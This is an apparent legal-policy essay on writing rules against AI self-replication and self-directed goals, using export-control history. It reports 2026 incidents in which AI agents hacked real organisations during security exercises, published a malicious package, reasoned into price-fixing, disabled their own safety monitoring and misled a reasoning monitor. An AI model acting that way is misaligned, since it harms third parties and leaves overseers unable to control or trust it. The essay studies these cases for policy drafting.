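BIS applied these techniques to AI models in January 2025, when it announced controls on advanced chips and on the weights of certain closed models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights (BIS, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). The new entry, 4E091, used a numerical parameter, covering closed models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train (the law firm Faegre Drinker, *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, 2025).

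Weights suit export law better than any other part of an AI system because they are a file, which can be sent abroad and arrive unchanged. The text in ETO's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* also covers training, and tells cloud companies to treat it as a red flag if certain foreign customers want computing power to train a model that would fall under 4E091.

The test-suite run would have been lawful under this entry, because the developer and the agent use the model without sending its weights anywhere. The research manager's chain of successors would have been lawful too, as long as the weights stayed in the building and no foreign colleague received them.

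The entry was never tested in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress, but two days before that date the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to enforce it. The announcement did not repeal the rule, however, and the law firm Pillsbury said companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, in the same document that set the new controls on data centers, and noted that the rule had never been enforced.

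### The order of June 2026

With 4E091 out of use, the Commerce Department instead sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June 2026 requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to either of its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

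The tool was an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells a company that certain exports now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to particular Chinese customers, but that this one was unprecedentedly broad. A letter takes effect at once, and the government does not have to write a definition. Without a definition, other companies cannot learn from the letter what they may do.

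The two sides disagreed about what the danger was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in minimising the problem, wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to "asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any software flaws". If that is accurate, the act that led to a worldwide shutdown was close to the test-suite run. Finding a flaw is the same work whether the person asking wants to repair it or exploit it, so what is dual-use here is an act rather than a good.

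Lawyers also asked what the export was. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things a control could cover: the weights, particular outputs and any access to the running model. The weights are the best fit, but they stay on the company's servers when a customer sends a question, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees. Outputs might count as "technology" if they contain information necessary to develop or use something already on the list, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Access is the weakest fit, since export controls have traditionally not covered foreign use of American online software. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

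Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar view from the regulations. Inside the United States, showing technology to a foreigner counts as an export only if it is a "release" of the technology, and a user who types a question sees no weights, architecture or source code. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from this rule, even though a determined engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. That exclusion weakens the government's best reply, which is that a rival can collect huge numbers of answers and train its own model on them. Commerce also relied on a provision about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. The textual case against the order seems strong to the extent that the order treated ordinary use as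 an export.

Members of Congress from both parties asked what standard Commerce was applying. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo and three colleagues, asked whether other models had the same abilities, what "principled distinctions" Commerce was drawing and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Kessler later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce first eased the restrictions for named organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff, Tech Policy Press reported. It then removed the controls on both models on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

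The June order was a step backwards from the 2013 reform because a maker of AI models could only wait for a letter. Under the reform, a maker of bearings can read six releases, check its files and, if still unsure, apply for a ruling.

### What a ban on conduct can borrow

Catch and release transfers well to rules on AI autonomy. A drafter can broadly prohibit AI systems from copying or changing themselves, then list the ordinary acts that are exempt. That list would cover temporary helpers and notes in an instruction file, much as export control releases bolts and washers. Naming them is safer than exempting "minor" changes.

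The rule about documents may work even better for agents than for bearings. Few manufacturers keep every design memo for ten years, but a scaffold can record the developer's request and then each command as the agent issues it. A law could grant a release only to companies that have such a log. The scaffold would have to write the log, because an agent that misbehaved might also write a misleading one.

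The research manager who approves every request without reading it is avoiding facts in just the way the arms-export definition of knowledge describes. If a prohibition on AI autonomy defined knowledge similarly, approving requests unread would no longer protect the manager.

The idea of "required" technology could narrow an activity rule to the work "peculiarly responsible" for a successor model's new abilities. That would settle easy cases, such as the company's payroll software, which the rule would not cover. Repairing a training program's tests is a harder case, because it contributes a little to every later model, and it is hard to say when such a small contribution becomes "peculiarly responsible" for new abilities.

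Numbers are useful for deciding which companies a law covers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 House bill, would generally apply to systems built with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Neither figure helps an inspector decide whether an agent chose its own goal, because nobody has found a way to measure that as convenient as measuring a valve's diameter.

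One release, (b)(3), would be dangerous to copy. It released the bearing from control because an ordinary product now contains it. That is sensible for goods, since there is little point in controlling a part that any foreign buyer can get from a washing machine. But a red line against self-copying with the same release would stop applying once companies had crossed it often enough, for example by selling several popular products that copy themselves to outside machines.

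An overly broad export rule also does less harm than an overly broad red line, because an exporter whose harmless part falls under an entry can apply for a licence, though this takes time and money. A red line has no licensing process, so every harmless act it covers is illegal. Its releases therefore have to be wider or more carefully written than BIS's.

### No border and no fixed specification

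Export law can be applied before a shipment leaves, when someone has to classify its contents and a customs officer can inspect them. R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where such physical chokepoints exist, since officials rely on serial numbers and inventories. Khawam (2026) is less pessimistic in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, and thinks controls can still work at the right chokepoints even after a developer has published a model's weights.

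The agent in the test-suite run crosses no border. It takes all its actions inside one software project, and none of them is a natural place to stop and check. A drafter has to choose another event to trigger the check instead of a border crossing, such as the start of a training run or the copying of weights to a machine outside the company. BIS's November rule already does something similar. If a data center begins selling large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies after its chips have arrived, the sale triggers a licence requirement, even though the chips have not moved.

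Goods also have fixed specifications. A 5 mm valve will still be 5 mm next year, so an official only has to classify it once. BIS extends its matching test to software by comparing design, logic flow and algorithms, which works tolerably for a program that does the same thing every time. It fails for agents, because the developer with the broken tests and the research manager could be using the same product, one to repair a program and the other to build the agent's successor. A release for agents therefore has to describe acts, and an inspector has to apply it to what the agent did in a particular case. Export officials had already discovered how hard that is when they defined an entry for hacking tools by what the software does, and caught the everyday work of people who defend against hackers.

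## An export rule that caught ordinary security work, and how it was repaired

The entry for hacking tools came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 states keep a shared list of weapons and dual-use goods and control their export. Members change the list by consensus, normally each December, and then write the changes into their own laws. In December 2013 they added tools for breaking into computers. Kevin Wolf, then the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no group of export-control states had previously tried to regulate offensive hacking tools (*Statement of Kevin J. Wolf*, 2016).

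The rule was meant to protect people from their own governments. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, records from the fallen regimes showed that Western companies had sold them surveillance technology. *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (Anderson, 2015), written with Human Rights Watch and four other groups, traces the proposal to the French and British governments. Wolf gives Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma/FinFisher in Germany and Vupen in France as examples of the sellers they had in mind.

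### What the definition covered

The members called the thing they feared "intrusion software" and defined it by what it does. The wording, which BIS reproduced in the Federal Register (2015), sets two conditions, and a program has to meet both:

- Its makers "specially designed or modified" it to avoid detection by "monitoring tools", such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", which are features that keep a computer from running unsafe code.
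- It takes or changes data on the device, or it alters "the standard execution path of a program" so that the device carries out "externally provided instructions". In plain terms, it makes a program leave its normal steps and follow someone else's.

Neither condition mentions whether the computer's owner agreed. The definition may therefore cover software that secret police use to break into a journalist's phone, as well as software that a penetration tester uses when a bank hires them to break into its own network and report the weak points. Testers need tools that hide and get past defences because real attackers' tools do the same.

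The drafters saw some of this coming. Their notes excluded three groups of products:

- debuggers, which help programmers find faults, along with hypervisors, which run several virtual computers on one machine, and tools for working out how a finished program functions;
- software that protects copyrighted films and music;
- software that manufacturers, administrators or users install to track or recover a device.

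They also left intrusion software itself uncontrolled, because anyone with an infected computer could "export" it by forwarding an email. Separate parts of the control instead covered systems and software for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software, and unpublished know-how for developing intrusion software.

"Communication with" turned out to cover a lot of defensive work. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, went through the tools that defenders use:

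- Most antivirus engines contain a sandbox, a sealed environment that runs captured malware and communicates with it so that analysts can see what it does.
- Recovery tools get victims' files back from ransomware by defeating the ransomware's own protections.
- Security courses and contests give students deliberately weak software to attack.
- Some programs test whether a flaw is serious by checking if anyone could really exploit it.

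All of them met the export rule's wording. According to Wolf, other specialists argued that products for patching software also met it, because a patch may have to get past a program's protections and change how the program runs.

In *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, Anderson compared the definition with the manuals and sales brochures of FinFisher and Hacking Team and found it narrow, covering only products with no use except surveillance. Anderson put Metasploit, a well-known penetration-testing tool, outside the control because of a general Wassenaar exemption for software that the public can buy without much help from the seller, similar to the mass-market note for encryption. A country that dropped the exemption would bring the tool back under control, and the United States proposed to do so.

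### The American proposal

The European Union adopted the 2013 changes in October 2014, according to Export Law Blog's *BIS Finally Releases Proposed Cybersecurity Rules* (2015). American officials were slower because, as they drafted their version, they began to suspect that the control was far broader than they and their advisory committees had understood. On 20 May 2015 they therefore published their draft as a proposal and asked the public what problems it would cause, which they had never done with a Wassenaar change.

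The proposal required a licence for every destination except Canada. It explicitly covered penetration-testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities" of computers. BIS would normally refuse a licence for anything that supported "zero-day exploit" or "rootkit" capabilities. (A zero-day is a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a rootkit hides an intruder's presence.) Bratus complained that these terms were trade jargon with no settled meaning outside a conversation between professionals.

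Part of the problem was specific to the American version of the rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2015), a digital-rights group, pointed out that Britain's version did not cover the reporting of vulnerabilities, while the American text could be read to include it. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) went further and argued that the controls put no restriction on research into exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw).

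Few of the people who wrote to BIS were reassured. The Federal Register's docket page, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), lists 264 comments, and Wolf said "virtually all of them" were negative. Google (2015) expected to need "thousands - maybe even tens of thousands" of licences, because its engineers discuss flaws by email and in code reviews across many countries. Rapid7, which makes Metasploit, warned in its *Wassenaar Arrangement Frequently Asked Questions* (2015) that the rule would restrict many penetration-testing and network-monitoring products already on the market. Both companies had money at stake, but academics and human-rights groups raised much the same problems.

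Apart from the broad definition and the burden of licensing, the main worry was the effect on research. BIS had proposed to leave information about a flaw and its causes uncontrolled, but to require a licence for information on how to exploit the flaw reliably. Bratus replied that software makers most needed the controlled information, because they give priority to flaws that an attacker can still exploit despite a computer's protections. The proposal also affected teaching, since export law can apply inside the United States and many of Bratus's graduate students were foreign.

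Licence applications would also delay fixes by interrupting the discussion between the person who finds a flaw and the company that has to fix it. The two are often strangers, and they may have to exchange details several times before anyone understands the risk.

By December 2015, 125 members of Congress had signed a letter of concern to the president's national security adviser, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' hearing record, *Wassenaar* (2017). At that hearing, in January 2016, State Department official Ann Ganzer said that with the information she now had, "clearly we would have negotiated differently" (Nextgov, *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber*, 2016). Wolf told the same hearing that the proposed rule would not become final.

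### The repair

The United States went back to the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017, and the group published new wording in December 2017. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes three significant changes, none of them to the definition of intrusion software.

The first change substituted "command and control" for "operation" and "communication with". A sandbox that watches malware communicates with it but arguably does not command it.

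The second excluded know-how that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to whoever is responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, to get it fixed. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with those responsible for dealing with it. Both definitions specify a kind of recipient and a purpose.

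The third excluded software that only delivers updates, if the update runs with the permission of the system's owner or administrator and does not turn the updated program into intrusion software or a controlled tool.

BIS issued its new American rule on 21 October 2021. It took effect on 7 March 2022, and BIS published a final version that May, according to Mayer Brown's *BIS Revises Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Used for Malicious Cyber Activity* (2022). The rule also created a licence exception, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports or ACE, which lets a company export without applying first. A company that wants to send a controlled tool abroad under ACE has to get through four checks:

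1. The destination must not be under a comprehensive American embargo.
2. The customer must not belong to, or act for, the government of a country on any of several lists of concern. There are limited exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan.
3. A private customer in a country on the stricter lists, such as China, must be a bank, an insurer, a civilian health provider or an American subsidiary. Otherwise the export must serve vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
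4. The exporter must not know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without permission from its owner, operator or administrator.

The fourth check applies everywhere, even to a customer in France. It supplies the condition that the 2013 definition left out.

| Export | 2015 proposal | 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A debugger | No licence | No licence |
| Unpublished details of how to exploit a flaw, sent to the foreign company that will fix it | Licence | No licence |
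| A penetration-testing tool for a private company in France | Licence | No licence, under ACE |
| The same tool for a manufacturer in China | Licence | Licence, unless it serves disclosure or incident response |
| A control console for spyware, sold to a government that will use it on dissidents' phones | Licence | Licence |

The table leaves out the rules for encryption. Many penetration-testing tools contain encryption, and if it is usable, the older encryption entries apply instead of the new ones.

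### Whether the repair worked

The text itself is good evidence that the repair worked for defenders. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm that a researcher may privately send a foreign software maker an exploit and an explanation of it, if the purpose is to fix the flaw. Organisers of bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, can count as people responsible for fixing them. Foreign graduate students in the United States may work with controlled material under ACE, unless they come from an embargoed country or act for one of the listed governments.

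The security field also seems to have calmed down. Grooten (2017) titled an article *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*. When BIS asked for comments again in 2021, it received only "limited public comment", according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Finalizes Cybersecurity Export Control Rule* (2022). Few comments are weak evidence of calm, since people also stop writing to agencies when they are tired of a subject, but the contrast with 2015 is large.

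BIS estimated that the rule would add 170 licence applications a year across the whole country, whereas Google alone had feared thousands under the old proposal. The estimate is crude because BIS had no shipping data for the new entries and instead multiplied total exports of telecom and computer services by small percentages. At 29.6 minutes per application, it put the annual paperwork cost at $2,520. That figure leaves out the hours a company spends finding out whether it needs to apply.

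Those hours are the basis of the less favorable reading. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) calls ACE "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow subset of exports. In *BIS Releases Interim Final Rule on Export Controls for Cybersecurity Items* (2021), Morrison Foerster expected the rule to add "considerable complexity" for the security community. Both firms sell advice on complex rules, and they were predicting difficulty rather than reporting harm, since they wrote within weeks of the rule's publication. But BIS needed 34 questions and answers to explain the rule in its guidance, which partly supports their view.

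One of the questions concerns a specialist who will train a business partner's incident-response staff in a country on the strictest lists. ACE covers the training, but if the specialist learns that a few local officials will attend, perhaps with their technical consultants, the course needs a licence. According to another answer, routine sharing of vulnerability research does not count as disclosure unless the recipient is responsible for a fix. Two researchers who swap unpublished exploit-development methods, as Bratus said researchers do all the time, therefore still have to check each other's country and employer.

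There is less evidence for the claim that surveillance vendors simply adapted. Gadgets Tech Gadgets' *Google says controversial export proposal would make the world 'less secure'* (2017), a press report evidently written in 2015, says that many such companies got licences when they could and otherwise did business in secret. It relies on documents leaked from Hacking Team in 2015, which also showed clients in Azerbaijan, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia, as well as in Sudan and Russia, which were under sanctions. All of this predates the repair, and a client list doesn't show which sales came after Europe adopted the control. Still, the evidence casts doubt on whether a licensing rule alone would stop a determined seller. The repair's benefit to defenders is much better documented than any loss to the spyware trade.

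### What a drafter of AI rules can use

BIS did not test the definition on people's daily work until 17 months after Wassenaar had adopted the text. By then, any change to the wording needed the agreement of 41 governments, and it took more than eight years to get from the first agreement to a working American rule. AI agents change too quickly for such a delay, so the Global Call's plan to agree on a prohibition first and define its terms later is risky if the agreed sentence already contains a word like "replicating".

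The choice of testers matters too, since Commerce's advisory committees included private-sector experts and still missed the problem. Wolf said that security specialists understood the rule's terms differently from export officials, and programmers and diplomats could easily differ in the same way over "copy" or "goal". A drafter could give several software teams the clause and a week of their own agents' logs, and ask them to mark every line that breaks it. If they mark 27 lines in the test-suite run, the drafter can still easily fix the wording.

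The 2013 notes exempted products, but any list of products that covered the tester's tools would also have covered spyware that works the same way. The 2017 notes succeeded because they exempted a purpose. Rules for AI agents need purpose-based exemptions even more than rules for hacking tools do, because a helper agent and a runaway copy may be the same software, started by the same command. Privacy International (2018) asked for both a well-defined target and explicit exceptions for research.

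People can fake a purpose more easily than the diameter of a valve, so BIS kept the right to request information about know-how covered by the disclosure exemption, to check that the exemption applies. Similarly, the scaffold's log could be used to check that a helper agent serves an assigned task.

A rule against self-copying could also borrow the idea of permission, and allow a copy only if the owner of the receiving machine had agreed to it. This would allow the three helpers on the developer's own computer but not a copy on a stranger's server. The research manager would pass this test easily, because the company owns every machine on which the successors train.

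## Telling a self-directed goal from a subgoal

The naive clause forbids AI systems to "set their own goals", so someone has to decide whose goal each of the agent's 12 plan items was. An inspector can look up who owns the machine a copy is running on, but there is no such register for goals.

Philosophers distinguish aims held for their own sake from aims held as means. A woman saving for a house wants the money as a means and stops saving once she has the house, while a miser wants the money itself and never stops. The agent's plan items are all means. It lists the failing tests because the list helps it fix them, so if the developer says a colleague has already fixed them all, the agent has no reason to finish the list. It would still have a reason if finishing the list were a self-directed goal.

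This gives the right answer for the test-suite run, but an agent's actions alone may not show which kind of goal it has. The saver and the miser make the same deposits, and an agent that rents a server to finish its task sooner issues the same command as one that collects servers for their own sake.

### Why a law cannot rest on what an agent wants

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines a goal as a mental or "internal anticipatory" representation of the state of the world that an action will produce. An inspector cannot look up this representation in an AI agent. Training adjusts the weights to improve performance without recording any aims. The agent's plan is readable, but it is text the model produced and may be incomplete.

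Asking an agent about its goal, or reading the reasoning it writes as it works, may not be enough to tell whether the goal is self-directed. Anthropic relied on this kind of evidence in 2026, after several Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The exercises required a model to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text called the flag. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In July, Anthropic said Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, the company wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

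The company changed its mind after experiments on the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Researchers showed the evidence from the run, one piece at a time, to separate instances of the same model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly concluded that it was dealing with real systems after only about 1% of its actions.

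The researchers then replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Its decision therefore can't have depended much on the belief it kept stating. The belief may have had some effect, because an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet did stop the model from uploading the package by its original route.

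Courts face a similar problem with people, since juries cannot observe a burglar's intent and must infer it from evidence such as a crowbar and gloves. The evidence about a model is better in one way, because investigators can replay the same moment many times with one detail changed. But the models' answers to Anthropic's questions varied with the wording, and its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Anthropic also had full access to the models, which a prosecutor might not get. A drafter can still use the jury's method and judge an aim by records and conduct.

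### Four substitutes

Four things that an inspector can check could stand in for the agent's inner aim:

- whether the aim traces to a principal's instruction;
- whether the agent stays within the permissions someone granted it;
- whether the aim ends when the task ends or someone cancels it;
- whether the agent gathers resources that the task does not need.

Suppose a second developer gives an agent the same chore. While listing the failures, this agent finds the password to the company's cloud account in an old configuration file. It rents 20 machines and uses them for its own experiment on how language models store memories. The experiment is still running after the tests pass. It fails all four checks, but with small changes to the facts, the checks would give conflicting results.

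To trace an aim, an inspector asks what it was for, then what that was for, and so on until reaching an instruction. "Find out why the login test fails" leads to the instruction "make the tests pass" in one step. All 12 plan items and the three helpers also trace back to an instruction. The note about the test database is a weaker case because it helps the next session more than the current one. The memory experiment leads to no instruction, unless the agent writes that a better memory would help it fix tests faster. Such a justification is easy to write, and a few of them can connect almost any aim to almost any task.

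Tracing also fails when instructions conflict. In a case from OpenAI that the blog thezvi quotes, the company had told a model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The public project it was working on had written instructions to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed those and posted publicly. Its aim traced to an instruction, but the wrong one, so a tracing rule has to rank the people and documents that can instruct an agent. A strict tracing rule would also punish welcome initiative, such as an agent mentioning a security hole it noticed in another part of the program.

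Permissions are easier to check because many of them are already settings in the scaffold, such as which folders the agent may write to, which programs it may run, and which accounts it may use. The test-suite run stays within these permissions if the developer gave the agent access to the project folder and the instruction file. Using the 20 machines exceeds them, because finding a password does not give the agent permission to use it. But an agent that is allowed to use a computing cluster could start a research project nobody asked for without exceeding its permissions. This is more likely when developers let an agent work under their own login, because the agent can then open everything they can.

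The ending check works for most of the test-suite run. The helpers report back and stop, and the plan has no further use once the tests pass. The check flags the memory experiment because it continues after the task ends. But the check also flags the note in the instruction file, which the agent left for the next session. And if the developer cancels the job at six o'clock, the rerun may still start at night because the scaffold never cleared its timer. Ordinary software often leaves stray processes behind, and they aren't evidence of a hidden aim. The check also doesn't work for tasks without an end, such as keeping a website running.

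An agent's resource use is hard to judge because what a task "needs" is vague. If an agent uses three helpers where one could have done the work more slowly, a strict inspector could call two of them surplus. A drafter could instead compare the agent's resource use with what similar jobs use. If most repairs of this kind use one machine and up to five helpers, 20 machines stand out and three helpers do not. But an incompetent agent that keeps repeating the same steps can use fifty times the normal computing power with no aim except to finish. And some harmful acts, such as deleting a colleague's backups with a single command, need almost no resources.

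Combining the checks has limited benefit. If failing any one of them is a violation, the note and the stray rerun are both violations. If an agent must fail all four, it can avoid a violation by logging one convenient sentence of justification.

### When the instruction is "increase revenue"

The developer with the failing tests gave a narrow instruction. Suppose instead that the owner of an online shop tells an agent to "increase revenue". Cutting prices, writing to former customers, opening a branch in Brazil and lobbying for a lower sales tax would all serve that goal. The experiment on 20 rented machines would also serve it, if it might produce a better sales agent.

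Tracing rules out nothing here. The ending check doesn't help because revenue can always go up. The resource check doesn't help either, because more money, computing power and customer data are nearly always useful to a business. Only permissions still limit the agent, and only if the owner has written them down separately from the goal. For example, the owner might allow the agent to change prices by up to 10%, spend up to $500 a month and email customers who have agreed to be emailed.

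Vague goals like these have already led models to misbehave in tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into price-fixing in a business evaluation, after earlier calling the practice unethical. An inspector can object to this without a theory of the model's goals, because a human sales manager may not fix prices either, however firmly the owner asked for more revenue. The security exercises were also vague. According to its July report, Anthropic left the challenge open-ended and prescribed no method.

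It would be better for a law to allow vague goals than to require specific instructions, because people use agents largely to avoid spelling everything out. The law would also list the acts that a vague goal can never authorise, such as borrowing money, opening accounts in someone's name or entering another organisation's computers. The owner would have to permit each of these by name.

Companies have a commercial reason not to build agents that stop at every unclear boundary, because such agents are tiresome to use. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. It trained one on tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. It trained the other without those tasks and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and the company released it as Mythos 5. Anthropic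 now thinks leaving out the boundary training was a mistake.

### What would count as a "core objective"

A drafter might protect only a few goals to avoid having to judge every one. According to Stan, Khanna's planned bill would ban models that change their own "core objectives". That term could mean at least three things.

An agent's "objectives" could mean its reward, the score that a training program uses to adjust the weights. The reward is computer code, so an inspector can compare versions of it. But it has no role after training. A trained agent that rewrites reward code is normally changing a successor's objectives, which a ban on agents changing "their own" objectives may not cover.

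The standing instructions in the scaffold are another candidate, and an inspector can read them too. The agent that added a note about the test database did not change any objective, but it would have if it had replaced "fix the failing tests" with "improve the company's software as you see fit".

The third candidate is whatever tendencies training has left in the weights. This is closest to what people fear, but it is the hardest to use in a statute because nobody can identify these tendencies by inspecting the weights, and every round of training may shift them, including training meant to make the model safer.

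A model can also stop following an objective that nobody has changed. In some replays of the PyPI incident, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. OpenAI likewise found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Forgetting an instruction is not obviously a "change" to it, although the effect on a stranger's computer may be the same.

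A ban on self-directed goals becomes workable if the law requires each developer to designate certain files as core objectives, including the reward code and standing instructions, and forbids an agent to change them without a named person's permission. The files' edit history would then show whether anyone had broken the rule. The rule would not address tendencies in the model's weights or instructions that lose their influence over time. It would also restrict which files an agent may edit rather than which goals it may have.

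### The definition against the incidents of 2026

Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents, each involving a different model that was looking for the flag it had been told to find. The company found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight, and attributes the harm to recklessness and biased reasoning about the evidence. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, though it has agreed to an outside investigation. If the conclusion is right, a ban on self-directed goals would not have covered any of the incidents, because the models' aims all came from the task.

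The ending and resource checks give mixed results:

| Model | What it did outside the exercise | Did the aim end with the task? | Did it take more than the task needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package and entered a security company's database | Unclear, because the session timed out | Probably, since it looked for money and a phone number |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Yes, when the company's system stopped responding | Arguably, since it downloaded many users' records to find one name |
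| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | Doubtful, since it carried on after its target shut down | Arguably, since it downloaded an outsider's files |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over an outsider's machine | It tried eight times to give up, but the command did not work | Arguably, since it collected further passwords |

Mythos 5 was going to use the phone number to register an email address, which it needed to publish the package. Its plan required all of this, so someone could argue that the task did too. The ending check gives an odd result for the early Opus 4.6, which kept working on an impossible task because Anthropic's software prevented it from stopping.

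The internal research model is the most awkward case for anyone who wants to regulate goals. In replays, Anthropic gave it a working way to quit without penalty, and it quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. So its aim was a means in the philosophers' sense, but in the real run the model still broke into a stranger's system.

Limits of authority do better, but they also had a gap, because none of the prompts said which systems were in scope. A law against crossing *stated* limits might not have applied, whereas a law against entering other people's systems *without permission* would have covered all four incidents. Opus 4.7 shows why the default matters when no limits are stated. It knew its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the name matched and the network could reach it. When Anthropic asked whether it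 had authorisation, it said yes in 75% of samples, but when asked who had granted it, it conceded every time that it had none.

Clear limits also changed what Opus 4.7 did. In unmodified replays, it acted against the real company about 69% of the time. A record showing that the business was years old left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining cases were harmless reading. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. But the effect of reminders faded quickly for Mythos 5, so a limit written only in the prompt is weak, and software outside the model has to enforce it.

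ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers two October cases in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI could not tell whether this was overzealous obedience or a tendency to evade monitoring.

### Regulating the origin of goals or the limits of authority

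People who want to regulate where an AI's goals come from worry that it will form its own, which is a different concern from recklessness. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a page from Rep. Sherman's office about a research bill, raises the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives. Adewumi and colleagues use a scale with three levels of autonomy: achieving set objectives, adapting to changes in the environment, and developing objectives of one's own. They argue that an AI system could replace the goal people gave it with one harmful to humanity.

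On this view, limiting an agent's authority does not address the underlying problem, which is that the agent has an aim of its own. Any list of permissions has holes, and such an agent has a reason to look for them. There is some evidence that agents' aims can stray from the assigned task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that some OpenAI agents risked failing their own tasks to help other agents, an aim that nobody had given them.

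That finding is the best reason to keep considering where goals come from. But the agents also had no permission to work together, so a limit on authority would have covered the same conduct without anyone having to establish a motive. Adewumi and colleagues concede that autonomous weapons at the middle level, which adapt but do not choose their own objectives, would be enough to threaten humanity's existence if they lacked responsible human oversight. A rule that applies only at the top level would not cover those weapons.

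A test based on authority also suits the faults that developers and testers report. OpenAI says one model tends to take unwanted actions "without permission in pursuit of the user's goal". METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. It grades each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Neither grade requires knowing where the agent's goal came from. The grades are rough, because a Claude model assigned the finer scores and many of the incidents come from companies' own reports. The word "knowingly" also requires a judgment about the agent's state of mind, but a statute could leave that word out when it describes what an agent may not do.

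Judging an agent's purpose is also risky because the agent's explanation can sway the judgment. One of Anthropic's automated monitors, which read the models' reasoning along with their actions, flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because the talk of a simulation led it to classify the activity as allowed. When researchers removed the reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%.

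The drafter should therefore forbid agents to exceed their authority and treat the origin of a goal as evidence of how worrying a breach is. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes that an agent must not take "externally consequential actions outside pre-authorized boundaries". The proposal is conceptual, and Ahn reports no working version. But "externally consequential" exempts all 12 plan items, since planning has no effect outside the agent, and it covers the 20 rented machines.

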